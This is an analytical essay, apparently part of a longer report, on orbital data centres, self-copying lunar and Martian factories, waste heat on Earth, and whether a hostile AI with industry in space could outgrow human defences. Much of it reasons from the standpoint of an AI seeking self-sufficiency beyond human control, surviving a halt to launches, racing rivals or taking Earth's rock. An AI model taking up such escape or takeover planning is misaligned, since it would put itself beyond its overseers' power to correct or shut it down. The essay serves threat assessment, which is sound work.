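Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years for three designs on Earth and three in orbit. The chips cost $25.6 billion in every case. On Earth, the rest goes mainly to power, cooling, buildings and staff. In orbit, it goes to solar panels, radiators, satellite bodies and rockets.

| Design | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, on the public grid | $37.6 billion |
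| Earth, own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Earth, own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Cheaper launches account for only part of the improvement in orbit. Forethought also assumes that the equipment weighs 17% less than on Earth in the $100 case and 54% less in the $50 case.

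Launches would have to become fifteen times cheaper than in May 2026, when Forethought published these figures, to reach $100 per kg. That depends on SpaceX's Starship. Forethought estimates that launches would cost about $93 per kg if each booster and upper stage flies ten times, and about $51 if each flies 25 times. By early 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship 11 times but had not yet reused an upper stage. In Forethought's slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts reach orbit during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030.

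Chip failures are one of the main costs of an orbital data centre. Forethought expects one to lose about 9% of its chips each year, based on failures in a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta ran on Earth. Meta's technicians could replace failed chips, but those in orbit would not be replaced, and the panels and radiators that served them would go to waste. Forethought allows for this by adding 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. It doesn't know whether chips would fail more often in orbit, where there is no dust or humidity but much more radiation.

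*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also published in May 2026, seems much less hopeful. It calculates that one megawatt of computing would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes, or 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt.

Turyshev puts the cost of power, cooling and buildings on Earth at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt can match that only if building and launching it costs $250 to $1,000 per kg in total. *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) puts the public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone at about $3,360 per kg. The obstacle is mostly price, although Tomaswick calls it a physics wall. Turyshev's calculation does not rule out orbital data centres if rockets and satellites become cheap enough.

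The two analyses disagree less than they seem to. Turyshev compares the target with today's public launch price, while Forethought asks what would happen if Starship made launches far cheaper. Turyshev's target also includes the cost of building the satellite, while Forethought's $100 per kg covers only the launch. At that launch price, Turyshev's target would leave $150 to $900 per kg for building the satellite. A new car costs roughly $20 per kg and an airliner more than $1,000, so a factory might be able to mass-produce satellites within that budget.

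Turyshev also estimates that a laser link sending data to the ground at a peak speed of 200 gigabits a second would average only about 26, because clouds and the horizon would often block it. This is a serious problem for a company with customers on Earth, but much less so for an AI that did most of its work in space.

Such an AI wouldn't need a data centre in orbit to be as cheap as one on Earth either. Companies will build on a large scale in orbit only if it is profitable, but an AI that controlled its own industry could pay extra for a backup. The cost estimates are therefore a better guide to how much hardware people will put in orbit than to how much an AI could.

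### How a radiator sheds heat

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and in orbit it can shed that heat only as infrared light. The amount of light a surface gives off depends on its temperature:

power per square metre = *ε* × *σ* × *T*<sup>4</sup>

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1, and *σ* is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Because of the fourth power, a small rise in temperature greatly increases the heat radiated. The radiator also absorbs sunlight and infrared light from Earth, so designers have to subtract that heat from what it emits.

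*AsterMind V1* estimates that a panel of 4 square metres at 45°C sheds about 4 kilowatts of heat if both sides face deep space. One H100 would therefore need about 0.7 square metres of panel, roughly the area of a small desk.

Forethought and Turyshev use the same law with different assumptions.

| | Forethought, cautious | Forethought, middle case | Turyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator temperature | 20°C | 40°C | 77°C |
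| Faces counted | Two | Two | One |
| Heat shed per square metre | 633 W | 866 W | 501 W |
| Mass per square metre | 3.6 kg | 2.4 kg | 5 kg |
| Heat shed per kilogram | About 175 W | About 360 W | About 100 W |

Turyshev's radiator is the hottest but sheds the least heat per square metre, mainly because the formula counts heat from only one face. Turyshev also assumes heavier panels, to allow for pipes, supports and protection against debris punctures.

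But 77°C may be too hot. Forethought notes that modern chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and heat flows from chip to radiator only if the radiator is cooler. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C. At 60°C, Turyshev's one-megawatt radiator would need about 3,250 square metres instead of 2,500.

These differences don't determine whether orbital data centres are practical. If Turyshev's design used Forethought's lightest radiator, its mass would fall from 34–59 to about 25–50 kg per kilowatt. Designers might save more mass by combining parts. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a satellite in which the sheet that holds the solar cells also serves as the radiator. Nobody has flown a radiator as light as Forethought's at the size a data centre would need. But even with 1990s radiators like those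 on the International Space Station, Forethought finds that the $100 design would cost only about 10% more.

### If the launches stopped

Suppose a disaster on Earth ended all launches. If an orbital data centre kept losing 9% of its remaining chips each year, the share still working after *t* years would be 0.91<sup>*t*</sup>.

The panels would also wear out. Forethought expects cheap silicon cells to lose 8% of their output a year, so it sizes the panels about 50% larger than they initially need to be. The table assumes both rates continue beyond the five years Forethought modelled.

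| Years without supplies | Chips still working | Power, as a share of the full load |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 100% |
| 10 | 39% | 66% |
| 20 | 15% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The losses don't multiply, because fewer chips need less power. The chips run out before the electricity does.

Making the constellation bigger would help only a little, and even a million satellites would add decades, not centuries. At a loss of 9% a year, nine-tenths of the chips would be gone in about 24 years, so a constellation ten times as large would last only about 24 years longer before it had too few chips left to run the AI.

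Whole satellites would fail as well. If collisions, faulty thrusters or other accidents disabled another 2% a year, only about 10% of the chips would still work after 20 years. The satellites would also run out of fuel. Without thrust, a satellite at 500 km usually falls to Earth within several years, and one with huge, light panels falls faster. At 1,000 km, a satellite could stay up for a thousand years or more.

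But an AI that moved its satellites higher to stop them falling would expose them to more radiation, and their memory would malfunction sooner. With 10 mm of aluminium shielding, Forethought estimates a yearly dose of about 150 rad at 550 km and 1,000 to 2,000 rad at 800 km. When Google tested one of its AI chips, the memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, though the chip had no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad. A chip would reach 2,000 rad after about 13 years at 550 km, but after only one or two years at 800 km.

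Repair robots could slow the decline. In a second paper, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) calculated that maintaining a one-megawatt cluster with robots would take about 6.6 tonnes of supplies and about 400 repairs or replacements a year. Most of these are planned, often to swap old computers for better ones, and a stranded AI could skip many of them. Only about 70 a year deal with parts that have failed or worn out.

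Turyshev's design stores enough spares for six months, or about 200 jobs. The spares could cover almost three years of breakdowns if every one matched a part that failed. After that, the robots could take working parts from dead satellites, but that supply would shrink with each part used, and the robots would break down too.

An orbital data centre depends on supplies from Earth, but it could keep an AI running through a disaster that lasted a few years, and perhaps long enough for robots on the ground to rebuild some launch sites and chip plants.

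### Factories that copy themselves

To last longer, the AI would need a factory that could build its own replacements, and the Moon is the nearest place with enough raw material. Engineers measure how self-sufficient such a factory would be by its closure, the share of its own parts, by mass or by type, that it can make from local materials.

High closure by mass can be misleading. If a factory can make every part of a 100 kg robot except 50 grams of chips, closure is 99.95% by mass, but the robot won't move without the chips.

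In the summer of 1980 a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that would copy itself. A rocket would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, including robots to dig up soil, refine it, make parts and put them together. The seed would produce roughly its own mass in new equipment each year. The team thought the factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The other 4 to 10% would come from Earth, including chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call such parts "vitamins", because the factory needs only small amounts but can't do without them.

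A colony that made 96% of its own parts by mass would still need about 40,000 tonnes of parts from Earth to grow from 100 tonnes to a million. If the deliveries stopped, it would grow until it had used up its stock of imported parts and then begin to shrink.

In 2013 Philip Metzger, whose estimates of lunar landing costs came up earlier, and three colleagues proposed a cheaper way to start. Their lunar industry would begin with simple machines and make only a small share of what it needed. People would operate the machines from Earth at first, and each generation would build a more capable one until the industry could do everything itself. In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could grow into 156 tonnes with 60 humanoid robots. If rockets landed 41 tonnes and manufacturing went faster, the industry could reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

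The launches would be cheap by the standards of space programmes. Metzger estimates that landing 12 tonnes requires putting about 48 tonnes into low orbit, which would cost about $72 million at $1,500 per kg. Building the machines would be harder, because nobody has done it.

The gap between the two results also shows how much the model depends on its assumptions. With about three and a half times as much landed equipment and faster manufacturing, it produces more than 250 times as much industry. Metzger and his colleagues assume that each generation of equipment can build the next, but engineers would have to prove that, and nobody has yet run even a small factory on the Moon. The paper gives good reason to think a lunar industry could start small, but much weaker evidence about how fast it would grow.

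### Why chips are the hardest part to make

A lunar factory could make girders, wire and simple solar cells with fairly crude equipment, but making a modern AI chip takes about a thousand steps and some of the most precise machines people have ever built.

The machine that prints the finest patterns on chips fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to make extreme ultraviolet light, then focuses the light with mirrors smooth to within a few atoms. It weighs about 180 tonnes, nearly twice as much as NASA's whole seed factory, and has around 100,000 parts. A chip plant also needs hundreds of other machines to deposit, etch, clean and inspect thin layers. Full closure would mean making spare parts for all these machines, and the tools that make those parts.

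Materials for making computer chips would also be hard to obtain. About a fifth of lunar soil is silicon, but chipmakers need silicon with fewer than about one impurity per billion atoms. They also use carbon-based chemicals to print patterns and gases containing fluorine or chlorine to etch them. Carbon and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. A factory could recycle them, but it would still lose a little each time.

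The Moon's natural vacuum would help with some of these steps. A small base also wouldn't need many chips. If it had 1,000 and lost 9% a year, the 90 replacements would fit on two or three silicon wafers. A commercial plant processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, so the lunar plant could use methods too slow for mass production, such as drawing each pattern directly with electron beams. But it would still need nearly the full range of equipment to make even one wafer.

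The machines could also make worse chips. Intel's first Pentium, from 1993, had about 3 million transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. A factory using the Pentium's technology would need about 10,000 times as much silicon for the same number of transistors, and its chips would be slower and use far more power. They could control mining robots but would be poorly suited to running a superintelligence.

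The simplest solution might be to bring spare chips. The 1,000-chip base would use 9,000 replacements in a century. If each weighed 2 kg with its circuit board, they would weigh 18 tonnes in total, which a few large landers could deliver. A thousand years' supply would weigh 180 tonnes, though no one knows whether chips would still work after being stored that long. The base would also need spare chips for its robots.

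So an AI that had solved every other part of the problem could survive for a century or more without making chips. It could not grow much, because every new computer would use up part of its stock of chips. Whether it needed to make more would depend on its goals. It could bring enough for a hundred-year project, but it would have to make its own if it planned for 10,000 years or wanted ever more computing.

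### The Moon or Mars

The Moon is a much easier place to start an industry, while Mars has more of the materials needed to complete one.

| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Average sunlight before any losses to air or dust | 1,361 W per square metre | About 590 W per square metre |
| Length of a typical night | About 14 Earth days | About 12 hours |
| Useful materials | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium and titanium, with ice near the poles | Oxygen, silicon, iron, aluminium, carbon, nitrogen, chlorine and plenty of ice |
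| Journey from Earth | About 3 days, at almost any time | 6 to 9 months, with good chances about every 26 months |
| Radio delay, one way | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Energy to escape its gravity | 2.8 MJ per kg | 12.6 MJ per kg |

The one serious drawback of solar power on the Moon is the long night. To run through it, a one-megawatt data centre near the equator would need almost 1,800 tonnes of batteries storing 200 watt-hours per kg. That is at least 30 times the mass of Turyshev's whole one-megawatt satellite. A nuclear reactor would avoid the problem, and so would a site on one of the ridges near the poles where the Sun shines most of the time. There are few such ridges, so a large industry would soon need power lines, reactors or power sent from orbit.

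The Moon's great advantage is that it is easy to leave. The energy per kilogram needed to escape a body's gravity is half the square of its escape speed. Earth's escape speed is 11.2 km a second, which gives 63 megajoules per kg, more than twenty times the figure for the Moon. The Moon also has no air to slow cargo down, so an electric launcher on the ground could throw it into space without a rocket. If the launcher wasted no energy, a one-megawatt power station could send up a tonne every 47 minutes. A lunar industry could supply builders all over the inner solar system with far less energy than Earth could.

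Mars would be better for making chemicals. Its air is mostly carbon dioxide with a little nitrogen, and its soil contains chlorine. Between 2021 and 2023, NASA's MOXIE experiment tested this on Mars by making oxygen from the air, though it produced only 122 grams.

The difficulty is getting enough equipment to Mars. SpaceX advertises future deliveries to the Martian surface at about $100 million a tonne, according to *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026), so 1,000 tonnes would cost about $100 billion. The same paper describes a computing satellite for Mars orbit that weighs 0.8 to 1.6 tonnes but supplies only 5 kilowatts of computing. That is 160 to 320 kg per kilowatt, several times Turyshev's figure for Earth orbit. The satellite needs bigger panels because sunlight is weaker there, and its radio and engines are heavy relative to the small amount of computing it supplies.

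Power on Mars would also be expensive. *Doubling Sunlight for a Human Mars Base With Orbiting Solar Reflectors* (2026) estimates that solar power there would cost about $410 per watt without batteries, even if deliveries became 40 times cheaper. Large solar farms on Earth cost about $1 per watt. So a Martian industry could grow large only if it made its own panels early on.

An AI would probably do best to start on the Moon, where robots could receive new parts within days and operators on Earth could help with only a short delay. It could build a second base on Mars once it knew which machines worked. It might also get carbon and nitrogen for the Moon from asteroids, which would make Mars less important.

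### How much faster could AI make this happen?

Metzger and his colleagues expected their plan to take about 20 years, without counting on superintelligence. A much more capable AI could design machines faster, test many of them in simulation and control thousands of robots at once. It could also use methods nobody has thought of yet.

Faster thinking shortens only part of the work. Suppose half of a 20-year programme is design and the other half is building, shipping and testing. If AI made design ten times faster, the programme would take 11 years. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take 10. To finish sooner than that, the AI would have to speed up the physical work too, for example by building several versions at once.

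Recent evidence suggests that the physical work can go quite fast. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days, according to Forethought. Falcon 9 made about 25 flights in 2020 and 165 in 2025, doubling its flight rate roughly every two years. But a lunar programme would probably go more slowly at first, because the Moon has none of the roads, suppliers and skilled workers that Memphis had nearby.

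Space hardware takes time to test. SpaceX has some of the world's best rocket engineers and excellent simulations, but in early 2026 it was still working on a Starship heat shield that could fly again without expensive repairs. A superintelligence might need fewer tests, but it couldn't know in advance exactly how lunar dust would wear down a bearing over ten years. On Mars, if engineers had to send a new version from Earth after each of five failures, waiting for launch windows alone would take nearly eleven years. Robots that could redesign and make parts on Mars would avoid most of that delay.

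The limits of today's robots are the main obstacle. Turyshev's second paper estimates that no more than about one maintenance job in 1,000, and preferably one in 10,000, should need help from outside the normal repair system. A one-gigawatt site would have about 400,000 jobs a year, so even a rate of one in 1,000 would leave 400 needing outside help. The parts at such a site would be designed for robots to replace, whereas a factory that dug ore, repaired furnaces and made chips would face much less predictable work. No robot has been shown to do all of that without people.

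These difficulties could disappear quickly if AI learned to do robotics research as well as people do. Once robots could build more robots on Earth, an AI could practise in a desert, running a factory that needed almost no outside supplies, before it sent one to the Moon. Such a desert factory would be the best early sign that a self-sufficient base was close. A rise in the number of AI satellites would be much weaker evidence, because they could increase a hundredfold and still depend on Earth just as much.

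To grow in space, an AI would need Earth's industry until it had such a factory. It would also need people to run that industry, unless robots had already taken over their jobs.

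## What it would cost an AI to leave Earth habitable

To keep Earth habitable, an AI would have to let sunlight reach the planet, leave most of its rock in place and limit the heat that machines gave off there. The AI might also grow more slowly for a while. The debate has mostly been about sunlight, which the AI could give up with little loss. The limit on heat would matter much sooner, and how much the AI would lose by growing slowly depends on whether it has rivals.

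### Sunlight

Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc, π*R*<sup>2</sup>, divided by the area of a sphere at its distance from the Sun, 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>. With a radius *R* of 6,371 km and a distance *d* of 149.6 million km, that gives:

(*R* / 2*d*)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

That is the one part in 2.2 billion mentioned earlier, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts.

An AI that simply left a hole in its Dyson swarm would lose much more than this, because the hole must be far wider than Earth for light from the Sun's whole face to reach the planet. In a swarm at 0.4 times Earth's distance from the Sun, just beyond Mercury's average distance, the hole would be about 840,000 km across. About 12 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it, roughly 27,000 times as much as would hit Earth. A second layer of collectors further out could catch most of the light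 that would miss Earth.

The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. A collector orbiting at that distance in the same plane as Earth would pass between Earth and the Sun every 124 days. It would have to turn edge-on only for the about seven hours it took to cross the hole.

Solar collectors beyond Earth's orbit would warm the planet by radiating some of their heat towards it, though they would not block its sunlight. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates that a partial swarm of solar panels at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3°C. The panels would cover 22% of a sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine. To cancel 3°C of warming, the AI would have to block about 1.5% of Earth's sunlight.

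It is hard to predict whether an AI would place its swarm of collectors inside or outside Earth's orbit. *Ground to Dust* (2025), a study of how collisions break up such swarms, finds that collectors on random orbits would last longest far from the star, though a swarm close in might gather energy more efficiently. Either way, leaving Earth its sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by at most a few parts in 100,000.

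### Rock

Earth's rock is a much larger share of what an AI might want. Peters's partial swarm would need 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon and more than fifty times the mass of the asteroid belt, so the AI would have to mine planets.

| What the AI could use | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 0.000000045% |
| The mass of the Sun and planets together | 0.0003% |
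| The mass of all the planets | 0.2% |
| The rock and metal of the inner planets and the Moon | About 50% |

An AI that could use only rock from the inner solar system would therefore give up half its raw material by sparing Earth. This is a better reason to think an AI would take the planet than any argument about sunlight. It applies only if the AI needs that much rock, and a swarm closer to the Sun would need far less. At 0.4 times Earth's distance, panels of the same thickness could catch the same share of the light with about 1/28 as much silicon. Panels work less well when hot, so the real saving would be smaller, but Mercury alone could probably supply enough.

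Earth would also be the last rocky planet an AI would choose to mine, because its gravity is the strongest. Throwing a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, a seventh of what it takes on Earth. But an AI that used all of the Sun's output could in principle collect enough energy in about a week to take Earth apart, so gravity would not protect the planet forever.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth, like a satellite, can lose that heat only by radiating it to space. If machines release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

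Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much it would warm. Let *Q* be the heat from machines, averaged over each square metre of Earth's surface, and *F* the sunlight the planet absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. If the average temperature starts at 288 kelvins (15°C), the warming is

288 × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The table shows what would happen if that use kept doubling.

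| Doublings | Power used | Heat per square metre | Warming | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | Today |
| 6 | 1,300 TW | 2.6 W | 0.8°C | Human greenhouse gases now trap about 2.7 W |
| 9 | 10,500 TW | 21 W | 6°C | A rapid rise of this size might cause a global collapse of biodiversity |
| 12 | 84,000 TW | 165 W | 41°C | Earth could begin to lose its water to space |
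| 13 | 168,000 TW | 330 W | 70°C | More heat than Earth absorbs from the Sun |

Six doublings bring the heat to about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, so Balbi and Lingam regard its results as underestimates. With typical feedbacks, the 0.8°C in the table would rise to the 2°C given earlier, and warming would reach the 6°C threshold sooner, after seven or eight doublings.

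Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that already reaches Earth, but they would still warm the planet because they are darker than most of the ground they cover and reflect less light back to space. Balbi and Lingam show that a perfectly efficient black panel would add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it supplied. Real panels convert about a fifth of the light, which raises the figure to about 1.5 watts, compared with about three for a nuclear power station. At 40 watts per square metre, a good output for a sunny desert, panels supplying 1,300 terawatts would cover an area slightly larger than Africa.

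Machines on Earth would still heat the planet if their power came from orbit. An AI could cancel the extra heat by putting shades in space. Blocking 5% of Earth's sunlight would offset about 6,000 terawatts of heat, enough for roughly two more doublings of power use, but crops would get less light and rainfall would change.

To keep Earth habitable, an AI would therefore have to move its heavy industry off the planet while that industry was still small compared with what the solar system could support. It would have enough energy for the move. Suppose it used 1,300 terawatts on Earth, 1% of that went to rockets, and 5% of the rockets' energy went into their cargo. The rockets could then carry more than 300 million tonnes a year away from Earth. That would take about 9,000 flights a day carrying 100 tonnes each, which might damage the upper atmosphere. But even a hundredth as much cargo would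 be a large start for an industry that could copy itself.

Heat would also limit the machines, since after thirteen doublings Earth's average temperature would be about 85°C, roughly where modern chips start to slow down. So an AI that ignored people could grow on Earth for only about seven more doublings than one that stopped at six.

### How soon the limit would arrive

Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, according to Balbi and Lingam. At that rate, it would double six times in about 210 years, but an automated economy could reach that level much sooner.

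In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses official US records of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year if robots and AI did all the work and the economy put its output into building more machines. Forethought, which interviewed Binder about this work, says the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

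Growth would be slower at first, because the economy has few robots now and would have to build more. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would double six times in ten years and nine times in thirteen.

These dates count from the arrival of AI that can do all human work, including running robots, and today's robots are far from that. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output if machines became more efficient, but making every machine twice as efficient would delay the limit only by the time output takes to double once.

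Damage from fuel and pollution could come before damage from waste heat. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate was more important and more plausible than a Dyson swarm blocking the Sun. Binder thinks oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold, but that coal and gas could power growth for much longer. An economy that did not burn them would have to build more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. At today's production costs, its output would double about every two years instead of every year.

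Early on, an AI that spared Earth could lose the most from slower growth. After six years, an economy that doubled every year would be 64 times its original size, compared with eight times for one that doubled every two years. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month rather than a year. Binder's figures suggest a delay of several years if there is no new technology. A superintelligence that learned to make solar panels much more cheaply might lose very little by giving up coal.

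### What a delay costs an AI without rivals

The longer an AI waits before expanding across the universe, the fewer galaxies it can reach, even if nobody else is competing for them. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach, even for a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light.

The philosopher Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three of them move out of reach each year. The reachable volume shrinks by one part in five billion a year, so about 0.02% would be lost after a million years and 20% after a billion. These percentages are nearly the same for any spacecraft that travels at more than 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

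Three galaxies may contain hundreds of billions of stars, so the loss is enormous by human standards. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential human lives if computers could simulate people, or more than 10<sup>13</sup> if they couldn't.

But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By Ord's figures, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

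The same arithmetic applies to any AI whose goal needs as much matter and energy as possible. If waiting a year raised its chance of success by more than one in five billion, it should wait. An AI that never left the solar system would also lose about the same share by waiting a year, because the Sun has roughly five billion years of normal burning left.

This holds only if the AI values distant times as much as the present. If it instead values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a one-year delay would reduce the value of everything it hopes for by 1%, about 50 million times the share lost in Ord's calculation. Such an AI would also care very little about galaxies it could reach only in billions of years, so the nearest resources, including Earth's, would make up most of what it wanted. Christiano listed this kind of impatience among the reasons an AI might kill people.

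Burning plants and animals for fuel, as Soares suggested, might give an AI a head start and let it reach extra galaxies, but the gain would shrink quickly as its industry grew. The figures he and Benson-Tilsen used imply that plants and animals on land hold about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, enough to power humanity's present economy for 23 years. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second.

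### What a delay costs an AI in a race

Now suppose two AIs of equal size are growing at the same rate. If one of them pauses for a time *D* while the other keeps doubling every *T* years, its size relative to its rival falls to

2<sup>−*D*/*T*</sup>

An AI that falls one doubling behind its rival is half its rival's size. Binder likewise notes that a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival if their economies double every year.

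The table compares this with what a patient AI with no rivals would lose. The comparison assumes that output doubles every year and that the two competitors eventually divide the available resources in proportion to their size.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost by an AI without rivals | Final share for the AI that waits in a two-way race |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 49% |
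| 6 months | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 33% |
| 2 years | 1 in 2.5 billion | 20% |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 3% |

By delaying a year, the AI in the race loses a third of what it would otherwise have had. The loss could be larger, because a rival twice its size might defeat it and take everything. It could also be smaller if the AI started out much larger than its rival. An AI that was already a thousand times larger than its nearest competitor could pause for a year and still be about 500 times larger.

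Giving up coal and gas would set an AI back much more than a single pause, because the gap with a rival that burned them would keep widening. With Binder's doubling times of one and two years, the AI that gave them up would be an eighth of its rival's size after six years. Sharing output with people would also slow growth. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. After five years, it would be a quarter of the size of one that reinvested everything.

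Even AIs that would all rather keep Earth habitable might ruin it, because each could fear falling behind if it alone held back. Human governments with obedient AIs could ruin it for the same reason. Binder expects that if the United States banned automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base, and that even if both countries banned it, they would have to keep every other country from starting.

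An AI would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth habitable if all its rivals accepted the same limits, because none of them would fall behind. They would have to be able to check on each other. Factories can't avoid giving off heat, which satellites can detect in infrared light, so it would be very hard to hide hundreds of terawatts of industry on Earth. But a rival could still build secretly in space and use its growing strength to break the agreement later.

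The pressure would also ease as industry moved into space. If the AIs limited their industry on Earth to 64 times today's energy use while their total energy use grew to a million times today's, Earth would account for about 0.006% of the total. A rival that took the rest of the planet's sunlight would gain less than 1% of that total. Most of the danger from a race would come earlier, after machines could run Earth's industry without people but before most of that industry was in space.

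Distance affects how much an AI would lose by sparing Earth mainly through this shift in where the factories are. Competition can matter more. A patient AI with no rivals could wait ten years to build a cleaner industry and lose only two billionths of the galaxies it might reach, even if all its factories were still on Earth. If two evenly matched AIs already had bases on the Moon but still built most of their machines on Earth, either could lose the race between them by waiting a year.

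## Whether distance would make people safer

An AI with its factories in space would use less land and give off less heat on Earth. But those factories would be hard for people to inspect or switch off, and a hostile AI could build up its strength there. Whether distance protects people depends mainly on how large the industry in space is and on what the AI can still do on Earth by radio.

### Could people defend themselves from Earth alone?

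The essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, argues that people could lose a war by staying at home. It has four premises:

1. Several superintelligences exist, some hostile and some defending people, because nobody used the first one to prevent the rest.
2. The defending AIs obey companies, police forces, armies or governments that do not expand into space.
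3. A hostile AI gets into space.
4. It can turn the resources there into a weapon that nobody on Earth could withstand.

If all four hold, the attacker wins and humanity may die out. The essay draws the general rule that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could build from what the defenders leave unused. It also applies this rule to science, where an enemy might make a decisive discovery that the defenders had not looked for.

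The second premise is plausible for a police force, which has no reason to mine asteroids. It is less plausible for humanity as a whole, since SpaceX, Google and several governments already have plans for space. But satellites that depend on rockets from Earth would add little to the defenders' strength. The third premise also needs to be stronger than it looks, because a hostile AI would need a self-sufficient base to threaten Earth in the way the essay describes.

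The general rule is too demanding, because the unused resources include nearly all of the Sun's light and most of the planets, and no defender could control all of that in advance. Defenders would be safe with control of much less if they could spot a hostile industry while it was small and stop its growth before it outgrew them.

The essay suggests pausing AI development, using a well-behaved superintelligence to prevent hostile ones, or making sure that the defending AIs answer to institutions that intend to expand into space. The last option creates a new danger, because the defenders' own machines would be far from the people supposed to control them. In Moravec's scenario, the wild machines began as a company's research division in space.

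### Earth's early advantage

A commenter under the essay replied that large structures in space are fragile. Even tiny debris can destroy a satellite, and wide, thin structures would be especially easy to break. An AI defending Earth could wreck such a structure for much less than it cost to build. The commenter therefore expected Earth to have the advantage at first and to lose it once industry in space had far more energy.

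The essay's author mostly agreed but thought the argument still held, because a hostile AI could build further away. The distance would protect the AI, but would also slow it down if it relied on sunlight. Sunlight is about 1/27 as strong at Jupiter as at Earth, and about 1/900 as strong at Neptune, so the AI would need much larger collectors to get the same power.

Military writers disagree about whether space favours the attacker. *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (Townsend, 2020) calls the common belief that it does a misperception, and argues that this belief drives states into a self-defeating arms race. Other writers think attackers have the advantage because defenders in space have few places to hide and are far from their supplies. The belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because if people and an AI each thought that whoever struck first would win, both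 would have a reason to strike early.

### Why the balance could reverse

Earth's industry has a limit that industry in space does not. As the previous section explained, about six more doublings of energy use would warm the planet noticeably. Suppose Earth's industry stops growing at that point, and a hostile AI starts with one gigawatt of self-sufficient industry in the asteroid belt. Suppose also that both double at the same rate until Earth reaches its limit.

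| Doublings in space | Power used on Earth | Power used in space | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.001 TW | Earth, by 20,000 times |
| 6 | 1,300 TW | 0.06 TW | Earth, by 20,000 times |
| 10 | 1,300 TW | 1 TW | Earth, by 1,250 times |
| 15 | 1,300 TW | 33 TW | Earth, by 39 times |
| 20 | 1,300 TW | 1,050 TW | Earth, slightly |
| 25 | 1,300 TW | 34,000 TW | Space, by 26 times |

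Industry in space would have to double about twenty times to catch up with Earth's, and Earth would keep a very large lead for the first fifteen doublings. People would have about two decades to notice and respond if industry in space doubled every year, but less than two years if it doubled every month.

Energy is only a rough measure of strength. Earth's defenders would have to lift everything out of the planet's gravity, and a cleverer AI might beat a larger one. But these differences would matter less after enough doublings. Collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would gather about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

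Catching up also becomes more expensive with every year of delay. If an industry that cost $500 million to start doubled every year, a rival that began four years later would need $8 billion to match it. Such an industry would gain about 94% of its final size in its last four years of growth, so it might look unimportant for most of its history.

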